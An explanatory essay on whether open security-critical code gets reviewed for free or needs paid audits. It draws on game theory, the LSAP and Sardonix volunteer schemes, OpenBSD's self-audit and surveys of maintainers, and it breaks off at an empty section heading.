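# Paid audits and volunteer review of open security-critical code

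## What is being compared: open code, reviewers and who pays them

Open code is source code that anyone may read, whatever its licence. Source code is the text that programmers write; computers run a translated form of it, which people can read only with great effort. Much of the software that the internet runs on is open. Outsiders can look for security flaws in open code, but this takes skill and many hours of work, which someone must either pay for or volunteer. Security specialists have argued since at least the 1990s about how much of this work people will do unpaid because the code is open, and how much requires payment.

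The argument matters most for security-critical code, where a mistake can let an attacker read, alter or block access to something the software should protect. *Critical Software Definition* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, formally defines a version of this category for software that the federal government manages. MeriTalk's *NIST Publishes New Definition of Critical Software for Cyber EO* lists attributes from that definition, including running with elevated privileges, controlling access to data and performing a function critical to trust.

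Encrypted web pages are an everyday example. When a browser opens an address beginning with "https", it encrypts the traffic and checks a certificate, a signed file that the website uses to prove its identity. Few programmers write the code for this themselves. They use a library, which is ready-made code that other programs can call, and very often that library is OpenSSL, where the Heartbleed flaw was found in 2014. According to the OpenSSL Conference (2026) site, OpenSSL has well over half a billion users a day, and the team behind it has around twenty people, including legal and support staff.

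A project's maintainers decide what goes into its code and handle reports of flaws in it. OpenSSL is unusual in employing its team. Most open projects are written by one or two people, many of whom do it as a hobby, according to *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. Maintainers are not necessarily security experts. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) notes that many may never have handled a security incident.

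Reviewing such a library differs from using it, reading it or contributing to it because only review is a search for flaws. Most users never see the code. Programmers who read it usually want to know how to call a function, and contributors want to add a feature or fix something that annoys them. None of this reliably exposes security flaws because, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1999), security has nothing to do with functionality. Two encryption algorithms can both run perfectly even if one is secure and the other is worthless. In one small case listed in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, a copy-and-paste error caused a command option to mark a certificate as trusted when it should have marked it as rejected for a given use. Defensive review means examining code or a design to find such flaws and get them fixed.

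### Who pays the reviewer?

Suppose that four people examine the same imaginary library, one that checks website certificates.

Joan runs a hospital's computer network and reads the library's code for fun in the evenings. Nobody pays her to do this, so she is an unpaid reviewer. Piotr, a computer science lecturer, reads the same files for a research paper. His university pays his salary, which makes him an employer-paid reviewer, as is a bank's security engineer who checks the library because the bank relies on it. Dilys does publisher-paid review because she works for an auditing firm hired by the company that publishes the library. Her colleague Henk does the same job in the same way, but his review has third-party funding because a foundation that does not own the library pays for it.

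To the maintainer, Joan and Piotr look alike. Both arrive uninvited, neither charges for the work, and people tend to call both of them volunteers. But Joan's attention depends on her free evenings, while Piotr's depends on what a university regards as useful work. The best early example of free expert review relies heavily on reviewers like Piotr. In 1999 the US government was choosing a new encryption standard, AES, from five candidates, and Schneier expected the world's best cryptographers to spend thousands of hours on them, more than any company could afford to buy. He explained that experts do this because they can publish papers about what they find. The designers of the candidates paid nothing for those hours, but it would be odd to call the hours unpaid, because publishing papers is an academic cryptographer's job.

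Dilys and Henk differ mainly in who chooses the code they review and who can insist on fixes. At the FOSDEM conference in 2026, Amir Montazery, who directs the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits of open projects, compared ordinary commercial audits with those paid for by outside funders. In a commercial audit, the funder and the audited team belong to the same organisation, so a boss can order the fixes. An outside funder cannot order maintainers to fix anything, because they may work for several companies or for none. But Montazery said that funders typically decide which projects are audited.

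Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for each valid flaw, are classified here by who funds them, though a bounty hunter who finds nothing isn't paid. Motive is separate from funding. OpenSSF lists protecting people, puzzles, prestige, profit and protest as reasons for looking for flaws, and Henk may enjoy a puzzle as much as Joan does.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

The imaginary library has a flaw in how it checks whether a website is genuine. A second certificate signs the site's certificate, a third signs the second, and so on up to a root certificate that the computer already trusts. A loop in the code is meant to check every signature, but a mistake makes it stop after four. Ordinary sites in this example need only two or three checks, so every page loads as it should. An attacker can forge a chain that needs five and name a genuine root at the end. The library never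 checks whether the root signed anything, so the attacker can pass for any website.

Henk finds the slip during a security audit. This is a commissioned, time-limited review by named experts, with an agreed scope and a written report. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open projects, says that in a set of its own audits, the auditors worked out how an attacker might approach each project (threat modelling), then reviewed selected parts of the code by hand and with automated tools in a fixed amount of time. The selection depends partly on money. Montazery said that scarce funding typically confines audits to the riskiest areas. If the agreed scope had left out the certificate chain, Henk could have missed the slip even if his work was faultless.

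In his report the loop is one finding among several. A finding is any single issue that an audit or scan lists, and it may or may not be an exploitable flaw. CNCF's *Notary Project completes its second audit* (2025) covers a review of software-signing tools in which the auditors reported 11 findings. They rated one medium, one low and nine informational. The audit led to two CVEs, which are public identifiers for individual disclosed vulnerabilities, so it would be wrong to say that it found 11 vulnerabilities.

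Henk first reports the problem privately to the maintainer, so that she can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it, and they agree on when to tell the public. This is called coordinated disclosure. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises her to acknowledge the report within a day or two and then to triage it, which means deciding whether the reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. She may conclude that the software works as intended, that Henk has found an ordinary bug, that he is asking for a new feature, or that he has found a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems, as the loop does.

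Severity is a rating of how much harm the flaw could do, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a running dataset from the research group Epoch AI, divides the scale into low (up to 3.9), medium (from 4.0), high (from 7.0) and critical (from 9.0). Henk proposes 8.1. The maintainer proposes 7.4, because an attacker must also be able to intercept the victim's traffic. Both scores are high, but a similar disagreement around 7.0 would have affected whether the flaw was counted as medium or high in statistics.

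They then agree on an embargo, the period during which they keep the flaw secret. OpenSSF cites a 90-day deadline at Google, 45 days at the coordination centre CERT/CC (whether or not a fix exists, with a few exceptions) and an absolute maximum of 14 days on a mailing list for Linux distributions. The maintainer writes the patch in private, because testing it in public would show attackers the flaw. She requests a CVE number from an organisation authorised to assign one, then releases the corrected version and announces the flaw on the same day. Users remain exposed until they install the new version, and a shop that never does so gets no benefit from Henk's work. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* therefore treats deployment as a separate phase.

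If Joan had found the loop instead, much the same would have happened after the discovery. In this example, the payment is for finding the flaw. The maintainer handles the triage, patch and release, possibly without any pay.

### Two claims, and what would count against them

One claim is that publishing code does not by itself attract much defensive review. Schneier made this argument early, even though he favoured open code. He wrote that security researchers are busy and fickle, and that he could name a dozen open security libraries nobody had ever evaluated. He repeated the point in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020), citing data from the code-hosting company GitHub. Vulnerabilities in open projects went undetected for more than four years on average, but were usually fixed within little more than a month of disclosure. The long delay is consistent with the claim but does not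 prove it, because competent reviewers may have looked and missed the flaws.

The claim would be in doubt if a sample of open projects, chosen without regard to fame, showed that outsiders paid by neither the publisher nor a funder had reviewed most of the security-critical code. Evidence that such people quickly find new flaws across ordinary projects would also count against it. A few famous cases would not be enough, since Schneier granted from the start that many good engineers had examined the security code in Linux. The records also understate how much review takes place, because people who read a file carefully and find nothing seldom tell anyone.

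The other claim is that paid review finds flaws and gets them fixed. Montazery told his audience that by 2026 OSTIF's audits had provided over 20,000 hours of expert review, improved close to 200 projects and led to more than 800 vulnerabilities being found and fixed, with maintainers fixing well over 90 percent of what the auditors reported. If these figures are right, the audits took an average of about 25 hours of expert time per vulnerability. But the figures come from OSTIF, which arranges the audits, and there is no comparison group to show how many of the 800 vulnerabilities would have been found anyway.

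This second claim would be weaker if other people kept finding serious flaws in code that auditors had just examined within the agreed scope, if maintainers did not fix the flaws the auditors reported, or if similar projects without funding got rid of their flaws just as fast. The two claims are independent. Openness could attract plenty of review and payment could still add to it, or openness could attract very little and the paid reviews could be poor.

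Counting known flaws cannot settle the comparison, because the count is the number of flaws present multiplied by the share that people have found. A library may have no known flaws simply because nobody has reviewed it. Suppose reviewers have found four of the 40 flaws in one library and eight of the 10 in another. The first looks twice as safe because it has half as many known flaws, but once every known flaw is patched, it still has 36 flaws and the second has two.

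Real totals behave in the same way. Epoch AI counted 3,009 new CVEs in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026, but software did not become nearly six times worse in that year. When the incident-response association FIRST raised its 2026 forecast, its researchers attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, including AI-assisted discovery, and saw no broad decline in software quality, as SecurityBrief US (2026) reported. Totals also depend on counting rules. Linux began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and went on to assign them to thousands of bug fixes. Cisco, by contrast, began grouping related bugs under a single "umbrella" CVE in 2026, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

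Two independent reviews of the same code can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are on both lists, a formula biologists use to count wild animals gives an estimated total of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the teams have found 14, which leaves six. But the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to catch the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so more than six probably remain.

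The same questions arise for a company that publishes no code. An AI lab, for example, might publish its security design, a description of how it protects its systems and models. Would qualified people examine that document closely if the lab did not pay them, and if so, who would pay for their time?

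## Theory: why readable code can go unreviewed

The best-known reason to expect free review comes from an essay about ordinary bugs. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) tried to explain why the operating system Linux worked so well when several thousand part-time programmers around the world had written it. His answer, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. He meant that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, they will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

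Raymond thought this worked because people can look for bugs at the same time. They need to talk to a lead developer but hardly at all to each other. Each new user also runs the program in a slightly different way and knows slightly different things, so a bug that baffles most people may be easy for one of them. Torvalds accepted the idea but corrected it, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Raymond cited Linux as evidence, since it ran for months or years without stopping. He argued that if the law were false, a system so complex, changed by so many people, should have collapsed.

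But that evidence is about failures that users notice. A million more ordinary users wouldn't notice the faulty loop in the imaginary certificate library. Schneier wrote in 1999 that no amount of beta testing (trial use before release) can uncover a security flaw, and that experts have to evaluate the code several times, from different angles, over years. He thought publishing the code was the cheapest way to get them to do this, though it didn't guarantee that they would.

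Schneier overstated the point about testing, since users sometimes stumble on security flaws. The programmer Jeff Atwood acknowledged this in the Coding Horror post *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, written after Heartbleed, but he thought finding the nastiest flaws requires knowing how the code works inside. He added that reading someone else's code is harder than writing your own, so programmers produce code faster than anyone can check it. He also said that only a tiny fraction of programmers have the skills to audit it.

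Raymond and Schneier agree that good code reviewers find flaws if they look, but disagree about whether enough of them will look, which depends on reviewers' incentives.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. A review that gets a flaw fixed is a nearly perfect example, because the fix protects every user who installs it, including those who contributed nothing to the review. In *Open Source Software*, Johnson (2002) applied the same idea to writing open code, as a possible explanation of why some useful programs never get written.

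In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone. When the game is applied to code, the players are the N users of a library, all able to review it. A reviewer gives up c, and the review gives every user a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody reviews the library, everyone gets nothing. The users decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

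A library's only user will review it, because b is larger than c. With two or more users, each would prefer that someone else do the work. In N stable outcomes, exactly one user reviews and the rest do nothing, but users who never talk to each other cannot agree on who will review. In the other stable outcome, each user abstains with the same probability, q.

For this to be stable, a user must do equally well either way. Reviewing gives b − c for certain. Abstaining gives b unless all the N − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). So:

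b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

q^(N−1) = c/b

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody reviews the library if all N users abstain, which happens with probability q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If a review costs half of what it is worth to each user, c/b is 0.5 and the probabilities are as follows:

| Users | Chance that a given user reviews | Chance that nobody reviews | Average number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |
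| 5 | 16% | 42% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% | 0.70 |

As N grows, the chance that nobody reviews the code rises toward 50 percent. Each extra user is one more person who might review it, but also makes each of the others less likely to do so, and in this game the second effect is slightly stronger.

The table understates the waste. On average, each user ends up with b − c, the same as if they had done the review themselves, so having many users benefits none of them. If ten users could agree to split the cost, each would pay a tenth of c. An outside fund can arrange this, but any user can also leave the funding to the others.

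The same arithmetic applies to Linus's Law. Suppose each user has a 1 percent chance of reviewing the code, however many other users there are. The chance that nobody reviews it is 37 percent with 100 users and about 0.004 percent with 1,000. Raymond is right if each user's chance of reviewing stays roughly constant as a project grows, but wrong if it falls about as fast as the number of users rises, as it does in Diekmann's game.

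In a laboratory version of the game, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But willingness fell more slowly than predicted, so larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often, whereas the theory predicts more often. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of three to about 100 people and found that volunteering did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew.

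Some people may volunteer because they like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a small group except one unlucky member. If anybody volunteered to give up $1, the unlucky member got $9, and only the first volunteer paid. When volunteers stayed anonymous, 22 percent volunteered at the first possible moment, although someone else might have paid instead. When the researchers promised to identify the paying volunteer to the room, 36 percent did. At a cost of $4, the shares were 15 and 19 percent. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that such people explain why thousands of programmers write code for Linux unpaid.

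These experiments are good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Diekmann's game, but they are a poor guide to security review. Anyone could volunteer in them by pressing a button and losing a few dollars, whereas reviewing a certificate library takes days and rare skills. If 15 percent of people are eager to help but only one user in 10,000 is qualified, a library with 10,000 users has on average 0.15 eager and qualified reviewers.

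### Finding flaws and writing safe code

In Diekmann's model, each user either reviews the code or doesn't, and one review is enough. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian let people choose how much effort to make. He distinguished three ways their efforts can combine, which he illustrated with city walls. If everyone builds the same wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, the result depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the result depends on the best shot.

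Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, applied these cases to software. Writing safe code is a weakest-link task, because the most careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability however careful the others are. Testing for vulnerabilities probably depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. They concluded that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

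The total-effort case seems to fit a search that depends mostly on hours spent, such as checking every place where a program copies data into memory. Some flaws are closer to the best-shot case. If only a specialist would recognise a mistake in an encryption scheme, a hundred general programmers reading the file for an hour each can't replace one. Varian found that in both cases only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort, and everyone else free rides.

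Suppose that a library contains a dangerous flaw and that every 100 hours of review halve the chance that it remains. An hour of review costs $100. If the flaw stayed, a bank would lose $100,000 and 99 shops would lose $20,000 each. The bank keeps reviewing until another hour would cost more than it saves the bank. It stops after about 280 hours, with a 14 percent chance that the flaw is still there. A shop reviewing alone would stop after 47 hours, so no shop adds to the bank's 280. But about 720 hours would be worth paying for if the bank and the shops counted their losses together, and that much review would reduce the chance of the flaw remaining to below 1 percent. If another thousand shops adopt the library, even more review would be worthwhile, but the total done would still be about 280 hours.

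Additional users leave the amount of review unchanged in Varian's model, whereas they reduce it in Diekmann's. The results differ because everyone in Varian's model can tell who will do the work, while Diekmann's users have to guess. Varian also found an effect that favours Raymond's view. If the work takes some people less effort than others, a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who can do it easily, so a total-effort system gets more reliable as people join. A weakest-link system gets less reliable, because a larger crowd is also more likely to include someone careless. An open project that attracts more reviewers and more contributors at once gets both effects.

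### When one user has far more at stake

Real users are even more unequal than the bank and the shops. Google's review of OpenSSL suggests that the largest user of a library may review it alone. But Diekmann (1993) pointed out in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that the equilibrium in which everyone guesses gives an absurd answer for unequal groups. If only one of three people watching someone drown can swim, this equilibrium predicts that the two who can't will jump in.

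He tested this prediction on students in Mannheim, who chose more sensibly than predicted. In one two-player version, the benefit was worth 100 points, and volunteering cost one player 10 points and the other 50. Only 5 percent of low-cost players abstained, against 81 percent of high-cost players. In groups of five, however, a player with a cost of 40 abstained 70 percent of the time when the others had a cost of 50, about as often as players in groups where all five had the same cost (72 percent). *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) covers the same subject.

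Unequal dependence on a library seems to help get it reviewed most when the inequality is large and obvious. A company that depends on the library far more than anyone else has a good reason to review it and no one else to wait for. If six companies of similar size depend on it, each can reasonably hope that one of the others will review it. They can't easily check whether anyone has, because reviewers who find nothing seldom announce it.

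### Findings earn more than clean verdicts

Both models omit the personal rewards of reviewing. Raymond thought that Torvalds kept his contributors motivated by giving them a part in the project that satisfied their egos. Academics get publications, and a good finding can help someone get a job. If such rewards are worth r to the reviewer, the cost in Diekmann's formula falls from c to c − r. With c at 50 percent of b and r at 40 percent, the chance that nobody reviews a widely used library falls from about 50 percent to about 10 percent. The dilemma disappears if r is larger than c.

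However, most of these rewards are for finding a flaw. A reviewer who finds one can demonstrate it, and the maintainer can check it without having to trust the reviewer. A verdict that the code is clean is much harder to judge. Suppose that half of all libraries contain a serious flaw and that a good reviewer catches it 60 percent of the time. If she reviews 100 libraries, she finds flaws in 30 and passes 70, of which 20 are flawed. Her clean verdict therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 50 percent to 29. But someone who only skimmed the code can issue the same verdict, so others have to rely on the reviewer's reputation to decide how much to trust it.

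A commenter on Schneier's blog described this problem in 2020. Someone who checks a piece of code and thinks it is good has no obvious way to tell others, or to specify which version they checked. He wanted code-hosting sites to record who had approved what. Sardonix, an early volunteer scheme, had already tried to give reviewers public credit. Anderson and Moore describe a financial approach from the researcher Rainer Böhme, which uses tradable contracts that pay out if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date. A reviewer who had checked the program and thought it sound could buy some and profit from being right.

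Without anything like that, a reviewer who wants credit has to consider the chance of finding something and how many people will care. Both were high for PPTP, a protocol for private network connections that Microsoft had designed internally and used in Windows. After Microsoft published it, Schneier's security firm, Counterpane, described its flaws in a 1998 paper. Microsoft quickly posted fixes, which Counterpane also reviewed, finding the protocol improved but still flawed. Finding flaws in an obscure library brings little fame, even if it has many. Reviewers are less and less likely to find anything in a famous library that experts have already searched, although its users would benefit greatly from knowing that it is sound.

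### Attackers read the code too

Attackers don't have a free-rider problem. A user who gets a flaw fixed shares the benefit with every other user, but an attacker can keep a flaw secret and use it or sell it. This imbalance grows with popularity. When a library gains a thousand users, each of its flaws gives an attacker a thousand more targets, while the existing users have no more reason to review it than before. Varian's paper includes a model of one attacker and one defender. If the attacker has the better ratio of gains to costs, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker still keeps attacking. If the defender has the better ratio, the attacker gives up. A single user of a popular library will often have a worse ratio than the attacker, even though all the users together would have a better one.

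Attackers also need to find fewer flaws than reviewers do, and *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* notes that finding a single bug is easier than finding all of them. If a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each, the attacker has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. That chance falls only to 86 percent if a volunteer gets one flaw fixed, but to 19 percent if a thorough review gets 18 fixed. Diekmann's assumption that one volunteer is enough is therefore too generous for code with many flaws, where fixing one barely lowers the risk and somebody has to keep reviewing.

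Each fix does more good if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, because it is then more likely to remove one that an attacker was about to use. Anderson and Moore cite research on the operating system FreeBSD in which the security researcher Andy Ozment found that people are likely to rediscover vulnerabilities. In related work on unchanged FreeBSD code, the rate at which people disclosed new vulnerabilities fell over six years. Finding flaws one at a time can therefore improve a program in the long run, at least if people keep doing it.

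### Predictions to check

If Linus's Law holds for security, the most widely used libraries should have the fewest security flaws, and paid auditors should find little in them. If users free-ride, leaving review to others, paid auditors should soon find serious flaws in famous code, including flaws that have been there for years. An audit that finds little is weaker evidence for Linus's Law than it looks, because the auditors may have missed flaws.

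Most experts who review code without payment from its publisher are likely to be people who can publish the result, or employees of a company with an unusually large stake in the code. Libraries that many medium-sized companies use, but none depends on heavily, will probably get the least attention. A scheme that asks volunteers to read and certify unglamorous code is likely to attract more goodwill than reviews, unless it rewards reviews that find no problems.

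Making review easier should help even if nobody becomes more generous. In Diekmann's game, the chance that nobody reviews a widely used library is close to c/b, the ratio of a review's effort to its value. Reducing that effort from half the value to a twentieth therefore cuts the chance from about 50 percent to about 5. Automated testing and AI models are the obvious ways to reduce it, but they also help attackers search for flaws. If they make flaws easier to find but not to triage and fix, unpaid maintainers should end up with most of the remaining work.

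## Volunteer audit schemes and surveys of contributors

Around 2000, several programmers tried to organise volunteer security review of Linux. They had open code and willing helpers but no money for reviewers, so their projects are a fairly direct test of how much review people will do without pay.

### The Linux Security Audit Project

The Linux Security Audit Project (LSAP) began in 1998 as a mailing list for people who wanted to search commonly used Linux programs for flaws. *Security-Audit's Frequently Asked Questions* (Graham, 2000) described the members as volunteers working in their own time who hoped to produce a sort of "verified" Linux.

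The LSAP had early success. In July 1998 its leader, Chris Evans, explained a run of security updates from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, in a post to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers publish flaws. Evans (1998) wrote that the updates came from a new search led by LSAP members. Most of the flaws they found also affected other versions of Linux, and some affected other operating systems. Flaws in two common networking packages, bootp and dhcp, gave a remote attacker full control of a computer. In an earlier message, quoted in Kogan (1998), the Linux developer Alan Cox listed some of the programs the group had covered, including a set of games, a mail tool and two graphics libraries.

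Members chose their own work. Anyone could suggest a program, and if nothing happened for about a month, they could write to Graham, who would try to find someone to look at it. Before starting on a program, a volunteer could ask the list whether anyone else was already auditing it. Volunteers therefore didn't have to guess what others were doing, as players must in Diekmann's game, but the reviews still dwindled. Less than four years after the project began, Crispin Cowan, chief scientist at WireX, which sold a security-hardened Linux, wrote in *Sardonix Security Auditing Portal* (2002) that the list had become "a very nice chat room" whose members no longer audited much software.

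Cowan was promoting a replacement, so he had a reason to be harsh. Evans had warned in 1998 that the list was mostly general discussion, but it was also producing fixes then. By 2000, according to Graham, the group had fixed far more programs than the eight he named. Without a count of audits per year, it is hard to tell when reviewing declined, or whether members had run out of easy flaws to find or free time.

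Another group, the Linux Kernel Auditing Project (LKAP), tried to audit the kernel, the core of the operating system. LWN, a Linux news site, carried its launch announcement in June 2000, and an organiser relaunched the project in December with a narrower focus. According to the LKAP announcement, the project still needed instructions on how to do an audit.

### Sardonix

Cowan replaced LSAP with Sardonix, a website where volunteers could record which code they had checked. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the site. At the launch, Cowan told CNET he thought people audited programs much less than everyone assumed. He guessed that the Linux kernel was getting a decent audit and the Mozilla browser wasn't, and he wanted Sardonix to replace such guesses with measurements.

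He planned to list unaudited programs along with their source code, so that nobody had to hunt for it, and to score both auditors and programs. An auditor's score would depend on how much code they had read and how many flaws other people later found in code they had declared clean. A program's score would depend on who had audited it. If Joan passed the imaginary certificate library and Piotr later found the faulty loop, Joan's score would fall and so, presumably, would the score of every other program she had passed.

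This was a clever way to tell careful clean verdicts from careless ones, but it only works if someone checks the same code again. Until Piotr checks the library, Joan gets the same score whether she reads it closely or skims it, and skimming lets her cover more code. Cowan realised that people might game the scores, as stockbrokers might trade needlessly to earn commission, and asked the public to help design the formulas.

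Poulsen (2004), in *DARPA-funded Linux security hub withers*, reported that Cowan heard many opinions on how Sardonix's ranking should work, but got "squat from anybody actually reviewing code". DARPA's money had run out nine months earlier. A handful of graduate students did the only audits on the site, because David Wagner, a computer science professor at Berkeley, had directed them to. If Poulsen's account is complete, Sardonix therefore attracted no volunteer reviewers of its own.

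Cowan blamed the culture of security research. Bugtraq gave modest fame to anyone who found a flaw, while Sardonix offered deeper appreciation to people who reviewed a whole program until there was nothing left to find. He concluded that "people don't want to play this game, they want to play the Bugtraq game". Theory predicts this gap between the rewards for finding flaws and for reporting that code has none.

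A column on SecurityFocus put more of the blame on Sardonix itself. The columnist argued that people audit software either for business or for private use. Some publish what they find, but many keep it secret, because praise on a website can't compare with breaking into a famous system. Sardonix had nothing to offer either group, and its leaders did too little to tell anyone else it existed.

Poor publicity can't fully explain Sardonix's failure, because the people who debated its scoring had heard of the site. They may not have been able to audit code, though, and better advertising might have reached some people who could. The failure also doesn't show that nobody reviews code unpaid. LSAP's members had done it a few years earlier, and anyone with a good finding could post it directly to Bugtraq. Sardonix is better evidence about whether volunteers will do the duller job of certifying code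 as clean, but that evidence would be more convincing if someone had run a similar site that paid its reviewers.

### OpenBSD's audit of its own code

The developers of OpenBSD, an open operating system, audited it themselves and got much further. According to OpenBSD's security page, the audit began in the summer of 1996 and the team typically has six to twelve members. They go through every critical component file by file. Several people with different skills often read the same code, and when they discover a new kind of flaw, they recheck earlier files. In about a year they fixed thousands of security issues, after which they found far fewer.

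The count is OpenBSD's own, and it probably includes bugs that nobody could have exploited. But OpenBSD had started as a copy of NetBSD, another open system, so outsiders could already have read much of this code, yet many flaws remained when a small team started looking for them systematically.

The team's method probably helped a lot. An outsider who finds a suspicious line must usually convince a maintainer that it matters. OpenBSD's auditors could change the code themselves, without first proving that an attacker could exploit the mistake. In Diekmann's terms, each review took less effort. The project also got public credit for preventive work, a reward that Sardonix lacked. When someone announced a flaw on Bugtraq, people often pointed out that OpenBSD had fixed it months before. In a team of at most a dozen, it is also hard to assume that somebody else will do the job.

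It is less clear how much of the work was unpaid. Some of the auditors worked for Secure Networks, a company that made a network security scanner, so their expertise and perhaps some of their hours came from salaried jobs. Committed developers can evidently do a great deal, but the auditors were reviewing their own system, so their audit is not an example of openness bringing in outsiders.

OpenBSD's audit also left many flaws behind. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied the vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, starting after the most intense period of auditing. Of these, 62 percent were already in the code at the start of that period. Code of that age made up 61 percent of the system by the end, so it had roughly as many reported vulnerabilities per line as newer code. The comparison is slightly unfair to the old code, because people had more time to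 find flaws in it.

In *Development practises* on isopenbsdsecu.re, a critic of OpenBSD lists some simpler mistakes. In 2019 researchers at the security company Qualys got past a login check because OpenBSD's developers hadn't considered usernames that begin with a dash. In 2020 Qualys found a flaw in OpenBSD's mail server that let an attacker run commands remotely, using an idea from a famous 1988 worm. That flaw was only about a year old, so the 1990s audit couldn't have caught it. The critic adds that OpenBSD's auditors don't cover the third-party programs that many users install.

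### What contributors say about security work

Surveys reach far more people than a mailing list does, but they record what people say they do. The best-known survey on this subject is the 2020 Free and Open-Source Software (FOSS) Contributor Survey from the Linux Foundation and Harvard. Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2020) emailed contributors to the most widely used projects and also published an open invitation. They received 1,866 responses and analysed 1,196, of which 603 were complete.

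The Linux Foundation (2020) reported that respondents to a survey of contributors spent an average of 2.27 percent of their contribution time on security and had little desire to spend more. The most experienced contributors, those with over ten years' experience, averaged about 16 hours a week on open code. For them, 2.27 percent would be about 22 minutes a week.

The exact figure is doubtful. Cloutier (2021), in *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation*, couldn't reproduce it from the survey data. He asked the foundation for the calculation and was still waiting three weeks later. The translators of the Japanese edition noticed that the report's appendix gives 2.83 percent instead. They also found that the increase respondents wanted in the share of time they spend on security is 0.06 percentage points in the main text but 0.43 in the appendix.

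All of these numbers are small, so what they cover matters more than which one is chosen. The category was "responding to security issues". Some respondents put code review under "other", along with answering users' questions and managing the community, and everything under "other" took about 5 percent of their time. A developer who spent an evening looking for flaws in a colleague's code could have recorded that time under either category. Someone like Joan, who reads a library but contributes nothing to it, might not have been in the sample.

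One respondent to Nagle and colleagues' survey of open source contributors called security "a soul-withering chore" and another called it "an insufferably boring procedural hindrance", according to *Open Source Developers Say Securing Their Code Is 'Insufferably Boring' and 'Soul-Withering'*. Yet when the researchers asked what outsiders could most usefully contribute, popular answers included security fixes and free security audits. Many contributors wanted somebody to review their code but didn't want to do it themselves. Many may not have known how, since 86 percent had formal training in software development but only 40 percent had any in secure development.

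Respondents also ranked ten reasons for contributing to open code. Recognition from peers was in the top three for 38 people and the bottom three for 216. This is discouraging for Sardonix and any other scheme that rewards people with prestige, though people may not like to admit that they enjoy praise, and programmers who add features are not necessarily the researchers Cowan hoped to attract. More people ranked money at each extreme, with 99 putting it in the top three and 326 in the bottom three. Three quarters of the respondents already had full-time jobs, which makes it easier to rank money low.

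Of the 577 survey respondents who answered a question about pay, 48.7 percent had an employer who paid them for time spent on open-source work, and about 3 percent were paid by a third party. The maintainers and core developers among the paid group worked on an average of 2.13 projects for pay and 1.2 without pay. The same person can therefore be an employee on one project and a volunteer on another. Nagle and colleagues warned that a critical project may have no paid contributors even if most contributors are paid for some of their open-source work.

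In mid-2024 Tidelift, a company with a platform for paying maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them. The title of its report, *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, states the main result. The maintainers said they spent 11 percent of their time on security, up from 4 percent in Tidelift's 2021 survey. Some of the rise may be real, but a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, had been discovered a few months earlier, and the attention it drew to security may have raised their estimates. The 11 percent is also not comparable with the 2.27 percent from 2020, because the earlier sample included occasional contributors as well as maintainers. Security work also includes much besides review, such as handling other people's reports.

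Tidelift also found that paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely than unpaid ones to adopt critical security and maintenance practices, as Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reported. The gap is smaller for some of the most common practices. *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior* gives these figures:

| Practice | Paid maintainers | Unpaid maintainers |
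|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | 76% | 68% |
| Automated analysis of source code | 75% | 59% |
| Fixes and recommendations for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% |

Paid maintainers were 12 to 30 percent more likely, in relative terms, to do these things. Payment may have given them the time, but companies may also prefer to pay for projects that are already well run, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Tidelift has a commercial interest in the first. Asking unpaid maintainers to do more could easily lead some to quit. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* reports that 59 percent of maintainers in a Tidelift survey had considered quitting.

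### Counting reviews of packages

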